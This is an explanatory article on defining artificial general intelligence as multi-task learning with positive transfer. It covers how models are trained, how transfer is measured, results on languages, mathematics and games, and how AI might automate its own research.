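# Artificial general intelligence as multi-task learning with transfer, and recursive self-improvement

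## What are multi-task learning, transfer and self-improvement?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do nearly every kind of intellectual work, whereas a chess program or a spam filter does only one. One common definition of an AGI is a system that learns a wide range of tasks (multi-task learning) and gets better at some of them by learning others (transfer). People concerned with risk use this definition because such a system might learn dangerous skills that nobody set out to teach it. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. The same people use this idea because AI might then improve faster than humans can check and control it.

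The terms for both ideas come from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

### Training a model

A modern AI model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit passes numbers to the next layer through connections of varying strength. These strengths make up most of the model's parameters, of which a large model has billions. They start out more or less random, and so does the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training as repeated correction, in which an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the model's mistakes on examples. Programmers don't write in rules, such as those of grammar, by hand.

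The examples are the training data, and the loss is a number that measures how bad the model's mistakes are. A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the model is predicting what follows "is". If it gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. At 90% the loss is about 0.11, and at 100% it is zero. The training algorithm calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. Researchers also measure the loss on text held back from training, because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it.

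This arithmetic takes computing power, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (in effect, single additions or multiplications). *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained on many languages, uses the standard approximation that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 2 billion parameters and 42 billion training tokens therefore needs about 500 billion billion operations, which is small by current standards. Training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

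Developers train general-purpose AI models in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes the most compute. It trains the model on a very large and varied collection of text, and often images and audio, which gives it broad knowledge but does not specialise it for a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as radiological images for a model meant to help in hospitals. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad, so the developer does not have to supply the right output in advance. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code runs as it should.

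A trained model can also learn from its prompt, the text a user gives it. If the prompt contains three product reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a fourth with no label, a capable model will usually supply the missing label. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so a new conversation starts without the examples unless someone saves them.

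### Tasks and transfer

A task is a kind of problem together with a way of scoring attempts at it. Translating English into Hindi is a task if someone can grade the translations, and so is winning at chess. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives a narrower formal definition, suited to problems in which every input has a right label. It defines a task as the set of possible labels and the function from inputs to labels that the model has to learn. It defines the domain separately, as the kind of input and how often each input occurs. Sorting book reviews into favourable and unfavourable uses the same labels as sorting reviews of kitchen appliances, but the domains differ. A word can change its meaning between them, as "unpredictable" does when it is used to praise a thriller or to complain about a toaster.

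Multi-task learning means training one system on several tasks, usually with shared parameters. *A Survey on Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Yang, 2017) describes an early design, a network with one input layer, one hidden layer, and a separate output for each task. Training lowers the combined loss of all the tasks. Errors on every task adjust the same hidden layer, so what the layer learns from one task is available to the others.

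Transfer learning uses similar methods but has a different aim. According to Zhang and Yang, multi-task learning treats all the tasks as equally important, while in transfer learning the developer cares about one target task and uses the others to improve performance on it. Pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it on legal contracts is transfer learning in this sense.

A system can handle several tasks without sharing anything between them. *Homomorphisms Between Transfer, Multi-Task, and Meta-Learning Systems* (Cody, 2022) defines a "trivial" multi-task system as a set of separate learning algorithms, each working only on its own data, grouped under one label. A rough everyday equivalent is a phone with a chess program and a translation program. The paper then proves that two learners which pass knowledge to each other have the structure of a non-trivial multi-task system.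 The proof does not require that knowledge to help the learner that receives it, and finding out whether it helps requires looking at performance.

Transfer is positive when learning one task improves performance on another or reduces the data needed to learn it, and negative when it makes performance on the other task worse. A chess player learning shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, experiences both. Looking several moves ahead and checking whether a piece has a defender are useful habits in both games. Other chess habits cause mistakes because the rules differ. A shogi pawn captures the piece directly in front of it, while a chess pawn captures diagonally. Shogi players can also return captured pieces to the board as their own, so someone who thinks of exchanged pieces as gone for good will misjudge many positions. Comparing how many games of shogi the chess player and someone who has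 played neither game need to reach the same standard would show whether the transfer is positive or negative overall.

Chess and shogi are closely related, so psychologists would call this near transfer. Far transfer is between skills that are only loosely connected, and *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* gives the supposed benefit of chess lessons for mathematics as a clear example. Far transfer seems to be rare in people. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled the results of earlier studies on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. It found small to moderate effects on children's cognitive and academic skills, but the effects were smaller in better-designed studies.

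Researchers have also tested transfer between board games on machines. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) describes networks that learned a game by playing against themselves, much as AlphaZero learned chess and Go. The researchers then moved the networks to a different game, or to a version of the same game with a different board shape or way of winning. Some transfers succeeded without any training on the new game, and others succeeded after fine-tuning.

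Transfer between human languages can be measured more exactly. Longpre and colleagues recorded the loss of a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language. They then trained a second model on an even mixture of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss in the first language. If the other language neither helped nor hurt, the second model would need 84 billion tokens, 42 billion in each language. The transfer score is (2*d* − *b*) / *d*, where *d* is the one-language model's 42 billion tokens and *b* is the two-language model's total. The score is +0.5 (positive transfer) if the two-language model needs 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 (negative transfer) if it needs 105 billion.

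The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly, using models of 2 billion parameters, and estimated scores for the other pairs from further training data. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Urdu and Pashto showed marked negative transfer with every other language considered. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't. At this model size, a second language on average hindered learning of the first more than it helped.

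One common explanation of negative transfer is gradient conflict. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) describes this as the situation in which two tasks' losses pull the shared parameters in such different directions that no single adjustment lowers both. A model may also lack the capacity to learn all its tasks well. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to raise its loss on each of them, and that this penalty declines as the model gets larger. A negative transfer score in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a much larger one.

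### What AI research consists of

The language study is a fair example of AI research. The researchers had an idea about how languages affect each other, wrote code to test it, used a dataset covering more than 400 languages, ran 774 training experiments and analysed the results. A company that read the study might change the mixture of languages in its next large training run, and would then test the new model before releasing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into much the same steps and considers how AI could take over each one.

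AI research begins with coming up with ideas and choosing which ones to test. An AI system could propose ideas or sort through a long list of them. In one early experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models), in some cases better than human experts did.

Researchers need code and data to test an idea. Their most visible use of AI so far is in programming, where coding agents write and debug programs on request. An agent here is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a file system or a web browser, so that it can carry out a job in many steps. Models also produce data, and developers increasingly train new models partly on text that older models generated.

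Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting the program. A large training run is harder because it has to be spread across many machines and can go wrong partway through. The people running it watch for problems and step in when needed, relying a good deal on rules of thumb. An AI system could help monitor and repair these runs, though Chan and colleagues found little data on how well this works.

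Then someone has to find out what the experiment showed or what the new model can do. Tests of a model's abilities and behaviour are called evaluations. AI systems already help analyse results, for instance by drawing charts and finding patterns across many runs.

A developer can also join the steps into one automatic process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system named The AI Scientist that goes from an idea through experiments to a written paper, with no human intervention between the stages. One version starts from code templates that people wrote. Its settings give it three rounds of reflection on an idea and ten rounds of searching a database of papers for earlier work. It can then run up to five experiments, each with a two-hour limit, and retry up to four times when an experiment fails with an error. Two hours is enough for a small test of a training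 method, but pretraining a leading model takes at least weeks on far more hardware.

"AI improving AI" means that an AI system does some part of this work and the next model is better as a result. The improvement might come from cleaner data, or from a change to the training algorithm that reaches the same capability with less compute (an improvement in algorithmic efficiency). People may still do a great deal. Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI takes on more of the research, human effort could shift towards verifying that experiments were sound.

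The process becomes recursive when developers use the better model to work on its own successor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for safety research, describes the result as a positive feedback loop. Google DeepMind expects that for the foreseeable future, AI systems in the loop will do much the same type of research as human researchers. They could do it on a larger scale, since a company with enough compute can run many copies of one automated researcher around the clock. Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" differ on how much of the work AI must do. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says AI has not yet reached that point.

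## Why define general intelligence by many tasks and transfer?

Under the transfer-based definition, an AGI is a system that can handle many different tasks (breadth), learn tasks it couldn't do before (learning), and use what it learns from some tasks to do better on others (positive transfer).

Requiring breadth excludes specialized systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played better than expert humans but could do nothing else. Requiring learning as well excludes software whose abilities are fixed when it ships. An office suite can check spelling, add up columns and draw charts, but it can do a new job only after programmers write the code for it.

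Requiring transfer excludes some systems that look more promising. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess, shogi and Go, so it had some breadth. But it learned each game from scratch, by playing against itself millions of times. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes it as narrow AI for this reason, and describes an AGI as a program that could learn chess and then apply its expertise to shogi. Researchers have since transferred similar networks from one board game to another with some success, so AlphaZero's lack of transfer was a result of how DeepMind trained it.

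### Fifty specialists in one product

The case for requiring transfer is easiest to see in a system that performs many tasks without it. Suppose a company buys fifty narrow programs, including a chess engine, a translator and a route planner, and puts them behind one text box with a small program that sends each request to the right specialist. The product passes any test made up of those fifty tasks. Luke Muehlhauser described much the same system in *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He called it "Kludge AI" and denied that it had general intelligence, partly because it wouldn't necessarily transfer learning from one domain to another. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had made a similar complaint about the whole field. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) quotes an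 interview in which he said that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

Now a customer wants the product to sort insurance claims. None of the fifty programs can do this, so the company has to build another one from scratch. A single system that had learned all fifty tasks with transfer might already be able to read a form and recognize a cracked windscreen, so it would need examples only of what is peculiar to insurance claims.

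*Learning Model Bias* contains a theorem about how large this saving can be when all the tasks can use the same internal representation of their inputs. If a system learns *n* such tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each is of the order of *a* + *b*/*n*. The bound for learning a task independently is *a* + *b*. Learning tasks together divides *b* among them but leaves *a* unchanged. Suppose, ignoring constant factors, that *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 9,000. Fifty separate programs need 10,000 examples each, for a total of 500,000, while one shared learner needs 1,180 per task, or 59,000. Adding a fifty-first task requires another 10,000 examples with separate programs and another 1,000 with the shared learner.

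The theorem assumes that the system learns its tasks at the same time, but the insurance claims task was added after the others. *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (Thrun, 1995) studies tasks learned one after another. In its object-recognition experiments, methods that drew on earlier tasks generalised more accurately from less training data. Both results depend on the tasks having something in common, and if the fifty-first task were unusual enough, the shared learner could need as much training data for it as the bundle does.

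Scores on the original fifty tasks may not distinguish the two products. In the MIRI post, Muehlhauser points out that his Kludge AI would, like people, be terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far better than average at a few. Its abilities would probably even correlate with one another, as human abilities do on intelligence tests, because extra hardware would improve many of its programs at once. Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, similarly cautions that the methods that score best on benchmarks covering ever wider sets of tasks may not be the most general. To tell the two products apart, a tester would have to give them a task that is new to both and record what each needs in order to learn it.

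Looking inside a system would not help much to distinguish it from the bundle, either. Some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, so they look a little like the bundle. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take this design as an admission that sharing every parameter across every task has limits. Such a model can still satisfy the transfer condition if its earlier training makes the next task easier to learn. And the fifty programs would no longer be a mere bundle if engineers found a way to transfer useful knowledge from them to the fifty-first.

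### Where the definition comes from

The definition does not seem to have a single author. Its parts appear in different works, and writers have differed on how essential transfer is. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, emphasised learning and described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Wang and Goertzel, introducing a volume on the foundations of AGI, included the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas, and treated the precise definition as something the field still had to work out.

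The closest early match for the wording may be Ben Goertzel's. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), which collects definitions of AGI, credits him with the view, dated 2014, that a general intelligence should achieve a variety of goals and, "possibly", transfer knowledge from one task to another. Muehlhauser, about as cautious on transfer, defined general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains and mentioned transfer as another idea that people often associate with it. As a practical test, he leaned towards AI researcher Nils Nilsson's proposal to check whether AI programs could fully automate economically important jobs. A large enough collection of job-specific programs could in principle pass that test, so it would not reliably exclude Muehlhauser's own Kludge AI.

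Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made a much stronger claim for transfer, calling it "the key to actually general intelligence" in one interview. He gave the example of learning a new board game. He had played so many that he would immediately apply rules of thumb from the others, and he said no machine could yet do this. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017) gives everyday examples, such as someone who can drive a car or chair a meeting and will usually cope with an unfamiliar car or group of people. In a later conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Hassabis said machines had begun to show some transfer, though he wanted to see a lot more evidence of it.

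Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues stated all three conditions most fully in *Cumulative Learning* (2019). They argue that an AGI has to learn many kinds of task in many settings, using what it already knows to learn efficiently, without damaging its existing skills. The insurance example leaves out that last requirement, since a system might learn to sort claims from very few examples but forget how to translate in the process. Thórisson and colleagues distinguish forward transfer, the effect of present learning on future learning, from backward transfer, the effect of learning a new task on those already learned. They reported that backward transfer was "extremely negative" in much of the machine learning of the time, since networks often lost almost all their ability to do earlier tasks. If "positive transfer between tasks" has to run in both directions, a system that forgets earlier tasks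 in this way does not meet the definition, however quickly it learns.

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes two ways a system can become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. The product with fifty specialists is an extreme case. In the generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks with little or no task-specific training because it generalises from earlier experience. Two systems with identical exam results can belong to different categories, because the distinction depends on the training each one needed to achieve those results.

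Ngo has also given a reason to expect breadth and efficient learning to go together. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he said that a system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb, but one that meets many different environments or has very few examples has to learn more from less data. He said memorising also fails for long tasks, and he described the ability to act coherently over days, weeks or months as another way to think about generality. The transfer-based definition doesn't mention how long tasks take. A system could learn hundreds of five-minute tasks, each more efficiently than the last, and still be unable to do anything that takes a week.

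### What the definition leaves open

The definition also sets no minimum level of skill, so on a lenient reading, the following systems are all AGIs. IMPALA, a single system that DeepMind built in 2018, learned to play 57 Atari video games. According to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's latest AI transfers its learning to new tasks*, it showed signs of transferring what it had learned from one game to another, needed a tenth of the data that a similar system did, and reached double the final score. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites later agents that trained on billions of tasks and then learned new ones as efficiently as people.

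Whether 57 Atari games make a wide range depends partly on how one counts, since they could be 57 tasks or 57 versions of one task, getting a high score with a joystick. Thórisson and colleagues make the same point with tennis, asking whether playing Roger Federer is a different task from playing Rafael Nadal, and how to count doubles or badminton. Researchers usually tell a machine where one task ends and the next begins, but it seldom gets that information outside the laboratory. Almost any system can be counted as broad if tasks are divided finely enough.

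Someone also has to choose which tasks to count, and mathematics gives no neutral way to choose them. The "no free lunch" results in learning theory show that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged equally over every possible function from inputs to outputs. An algorithm that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim of general learning presupposes a particular distribution of tasks, even if unstated.

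Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, apply this argument to people. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess, they write, only because other humans are so bad at it, and any modern computer can run a program that beats him. They think humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival and don't notice the rest. Hassabis has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain ever has enough of those. The transfer-based definition can hold whichever side is right, because it requires a wide range of tasks rather than all of them. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) also accepts that unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources. But testing the same system on tasks drawn from paid work and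 on tasks drawn from video games could lead to opposite conclusions, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

The word "positive" also needs interpreting. It can sensibly be read to mean that learning one task should help with others on balance, or often enough, though the definition gives no figure for either. If every task had to help every other, nothing would qualify. For example, a chess player whose habits cause mistakes in shogi would fail.

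Goldfeder and colleagues also use negative transfer to argue against generality as a goal. They say that, with limited resources, a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a dedicated protein-folding system at folding proteins. They may well be right, but their argument is about the best possible performance on one known task, while the transfer-based definition is about how efficiently a system learns a new one. A hospital that wants the most accurate reading of one kind of scan has reason to buy the specialized system, even if a more general system could learn to read a new kind of scan from far fewer examples.

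The hardest question for current systems is whether in-context learning, from examples in a prompt, counts as learning. If it does, present models learn an enormous range of tasks using very few resources. But in-context learning leaves no lasting change in the model, and Thórisson and colleagues want new information to become part of the system's existing body of knowledge. Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet". Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects instead that a person still has to choose the prompt, and so does some of the work of adapting to the task.

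If only lasting changes count as learning, a released model with fixed parameters learns nothing and fails the definition, however much it can do. But its developer can still fine-tune it on insurance claims, usually with far less data than training a new model from scratch would take. Whether the system meets the definition therefore depends on whether "the system" means the model that customers use or that model together with the process that trains it. The same ambiguity affects AlphaZero, because the training process, rather than any single trained network, learned three games.

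One could accept the lenient reading, because a definition can identify a kind of thing without setting a level of ability. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds, but their machine was still an aeroplane. Similarly, IMPALA could be a very weak example of the kind of system the definition describes. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) supports a similar reading, since it describes AGI as limited in scope but adaptive and extensible, much like intelligence in animals and people.

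The level of generality then needs a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who objected to an earlier scheme that sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general". An agent at the lowest level masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related domains. An agent at the highest level can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks. IMPALA would presumably rank near the bottom.

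This reply saves the definition but makes the label much less informative. If an Atari-playing system from 2018 qualifies, then an employer or regulator who learns that a system is an AGI still knows very little about what it can do. They would also need to know which tasks it can learn, how well it can learn to do them, and how much data and compute each new task takes.

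## How is transfer measured, and do current AI systems show it?

A tester can measure breadth by scoring one system on many tasks. Measuring transfer requires comparing at least two systems, one that learned other tasks beforehand and one that didn't, and usually training both.

### Measuring transfer

The simplest measure of transfer is how much better a model scores on one task when it has learned another task first. Suppose a model learns task B from 10,000 examples and scores 60% on a test. If an identical model learns task A, then trains on the same 10,000 examples of B and scores 72%, the transfer from A to B is 12 percentage points.

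Percentage-point gains are hard to compare between tasks, since going from 60% to 72% may be easy on one test and very hard on another. Researchers therefore often convert the gain into data. If a model that has learned A reaches 72% on B with 10,000 examples, and a model starting from scratch needs 40,000, learning A saved 30,000 examples, a fourfold reduction. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a paper about agents that follow instructions in a simulated playroom, reports that agents trained on all the playroom's language games needed only an eighth of the data for one game to reach 60% of full performance on it. Agents trained on that eighth alone reached 7%.

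Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving for language models that read ordinary text and then learned the programming language Python. In one case they fine-tuned a small model on 300,000 characters of Python. A model of the same size with no pretraining would have needed about 1,000 times as much Python to do as well. Where Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted their results:

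*D*<sub>T</sub> = *k* × *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>0.18</sup> × *N*<sup>0.38</sup>

*D*<sub>T</sub> is the amount of extra Python that would have helped as much as pretraining did, *D*<sub>F</sub> is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, *N* is the number of parameters and *k* is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies *D*<sub>T</sub> by about 2.4. Fine-tuning on ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5, so a thousandfold data saving would shrink to about 150-fold. The data saving therefore depends on how much data the model had for the new task.

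More pretraining can't always make up for missing examples of the new task. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes that the loss on the new task is (*Ap*<sup>−α</sup> + *G*) × *f*<sup>−β</sup> plus a constant, where *p* is the amount of pretraining data and *f* the amount of fine-tuning data. As *p* grows, *Ap*<sup>−α</sup> approaches zero, but *G* stays the same. *G*, the "transfer gap", represents the part of the new task that the model can only learn from examples of that task.

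If the example includes a third task, C, a model that learns C alone might score 70%, while one that learned A and B first might score 66%. The average score on B and C would still rise, from 65% to 69%, so researchers have to report each task separately to show the drop on C. With many tasks, they usually use a matrix, with a row for each task the model trained on and a column for each task it was tested on.

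When a model learns tasks one after another, the order matters as well. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the model on every task each time it finishes learning one. Here is how that might look for A, B and C, with invented scores:

| | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
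| After learning A | 80% | 15% | 10% |
| After learning A, then B | 76% | 72% | 10% |
| After learning A, then B, then C | 74% | 71% | 66% |
| Separate model that learned only that task | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between when the model finishes learning it and the end of the sequence. Task A's score falls by 6 points and task B's by 1, so backward transfer is −3.5. Researchers call a large negative value catastrophic forgetting.

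Forward transfer has two common definitions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it before the model trains on the new task. After learning A, the model scores 15% on B, up from 10% before any training, and learning A and B doesn't change its score on C, so forward transfer averages +2.5 points. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the model's score after training on the new task with that of a separate model trained only on that task. By that definition, B gains 12 points and C loses 4, for an average of +4. The transfer-based definition of AGI is about how well a system learns new tasks, so the comparison after training suits it better.

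### How a measurement can mislead

In the example, the model that learned A before B had more total training than the model that learned only B. If learning A took 100,000 examples and saved 30,000 examples on B, it would not be worthwhile unless A were also useful for something else. Hernandez and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained model usually takes less compute than training from scratch, but they did not count the compute used for pretraining. Leaving it out is reasonable only for someone who can download a pretrained model instead of having to build one.

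Comparing models released by different companies is harder still, because they differ in much more than the tasks they learned. To address this, *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared 18 released models with the models they were built from. It then trained three more from the same starting model with the same settings, each on data from a different domain.

A model may also have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training, and so do well on B by remembering answers. Removing the questions from the training data doesn't solve the whole problem, as *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows. The researchers kept four standard benchmarks out of their training data, but the model's score on one of them, MATH-500, still rose from 13% to 55% after it learned to imitate worked examples. The starting score was low largely because the model didn't write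 its answers in a form the grading program could read. The researchers attribute the real transfer to the later reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 65%.

Finally, the two tasks may be almost the same. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to control one robot arm succeeded 63.9% of the time on that arm and 62.2% on a different one. This transfer is useful, but it is much narrower than chess training improving a model's work on insurance claims. The tasks and scenes were the same for both arms, and the model gave its commands as positions of the robot's hand, which apply to either arm.

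### What a theorem about generality proves

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure a model's generality instead of its intelligence. It presents generality as a multi-task learning problem and offers in support a theorem that using *n* tasks instead of one shrinks a bound on the error by a factor of about √*n*. Readers could easily take this to mean that learning more tasks makes a model better at each one.

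The proof bounds how far a model's average result on a sample of tasks could be from its true average over the much larger collection they came from. The sample consists of *n* tasks drawn at random, with the model tested on *m* examples of each. Testing more tasks makes the estimate more reliable, just as interviewing more voters makes a poll more reliable. The bound also covers a model that someone chose because its average was good, but it doesn't compare a model that learned many tasks with one that learned few. The average for a bundle of fifty unconnected programs would be equally reliable. In the theorem in *Learning Model Bias*, by contrast, a shared representation reduces the number of examples each task needs.

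The final step also contains a mistake. The proof correctly shows that the error has two parts, one proportional to 1/√*m* and the other to 1/√*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. The conclusion replaces their sum with 1/√(*nm*), which is much smaller and doesn't follow. With 100 tasks and 10,000 examples of each, the sum is 0.11, while the conclusion gives 0.001. The smaller figure would be right for the average over the 100 tested tasks, but it is wrong for untested tasks, which are the ones that matter for generality.

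### Early systems

Experiments before 2025 had already found that learning tasks together can help or hurt performance. IMPALA, DeepMind's 2018 system, benefited from learning 30 tasks together in a simulated 3D world. On the 57 Atari games, however, a single agent that learned them all scored a median of about 60% of human level, against about 192% for agents that each learned one game. Xu, Wu and colleagues noted in *Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) that training one agent on several movement tasks in the ordinary way gave poor results and sometimes failed, because the tasks interfered with each other. They instead trained a separate expert for each task and had a single agent learn from all the experts. That agent did better than single-task agents on some tasks and nearly as well on the rest.

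Most of this work stayed within one kind of task. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) found one notable exception, DeepMind's Gato (2022), a single network that handled images, text and decision-making tasks. Gato's breadth is impressive, but it doesn't show that learning any of these tasks helped with another. In robotics, the *Open X-Embodiment* project (2023) pooled more than a million recorded movement sequences from 22 kinds of robot to let researchers test whether one robot's experience helps another.

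### Between languages

The transfer matrix that Longpre and colleagues built covers 38 languages. Languages that share a script have an average transfer score of −0.23. At that score, a two-language model needs about 94 billion tokens, 47 billion of them in the language being tested, to match a one-language model trained on 42 billion. Adding the second language therefore increases the amount of text needed in the tested language by about 12%.

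The matrix is also asymmetric. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi do not. Across all pairs, the correlation between how much one language helps another and how much that language helps it in return is −0.11, which is close to zero.

These results come from models of a fixed size. Longpre and colleagues also estimated that covering four times as many languages equally well takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, so here the languages do help each other. But the saving in compute is small. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text, so the larger model needs a little over 3.8 times the original compute, while four separate models of the original size, each trained on a quarter of the languages, would need 4 times.

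Whether earlier learning helps also depends on how much text the new language has. Longpre and colleagues took a model already trained on about 420 languages and continued training it on one. At first it did better than a model trained from scratch, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Hernandez and colleagues saw something similar with Python, where pretraining on text made their smallest models worse once there was plenty of Python to train on. They call this "ossification" because the earlier training seemed to make the model less able to adapt. Earlier training is therefore well worth having for a language with little written text, but it may hurt performance in English.

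### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers train language models heavily on mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes models better at anything else. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer.

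Both copies improved at mathematics, from an average of 27.7 to 49.8 with imitation and 53.8 with reinforcement. On tests that require little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions about format, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement but fell to 21.1 with imitation. So the same mathematics problems produced positive transfer with reinforcement and severe negative transfer with imitation. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern across the more than 20 released models they tested, though those models also differ in other ways.

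On four other reasoning tests, in science, medicine, programming and planning, the average score rose from 30.2 to 45.3 with imitation and 51.0 with reinforcement. (The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement, but the four scores average 51.0.) About two-thirds of the reinforcement gain comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The low starting score may partly reflect answers in the wrong form, as it did on MATH-500. Without the planning test, the average gain is about 9.5 points, which is still substantial. The programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 with reinforcement but fell to 21.9 with imitation.

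The same test shows how a summary measure can mislead. Huan and colleagues calculate a Transferability Index by dividing a model's average percentage gain on other tests by its average percentage gain in mathematics. A second imitation model, which copied shorter solutions, has an index of +742 for other reasoning, compared with +80 for the reinforcement model, even though it scored lower on those tests. Its index is so high because it improved little at mathematics, which makes the denominator small, and because its planning score started near zero, which makes the percentage gain very large.

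Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, built a full matrix for four subjects. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement on 5,000 problems each. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from the start of training to the end:

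| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every number is positive, but the gains in the mathematics column may not be evidence of transfer. Training on puzzles about liars raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, and the puzzles probably did not teach the model much algebra. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement learning brings it out.

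Other experiments fit this explanation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model grading the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. But training with an automatic answer checker soon stopped improving performance on open-ended requests, whichever prompts the researchers used. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models that practised games did poorly at the games but still improved by 21.8% at algebra. Training on algorithmic tasks, which are close to programming, improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%.

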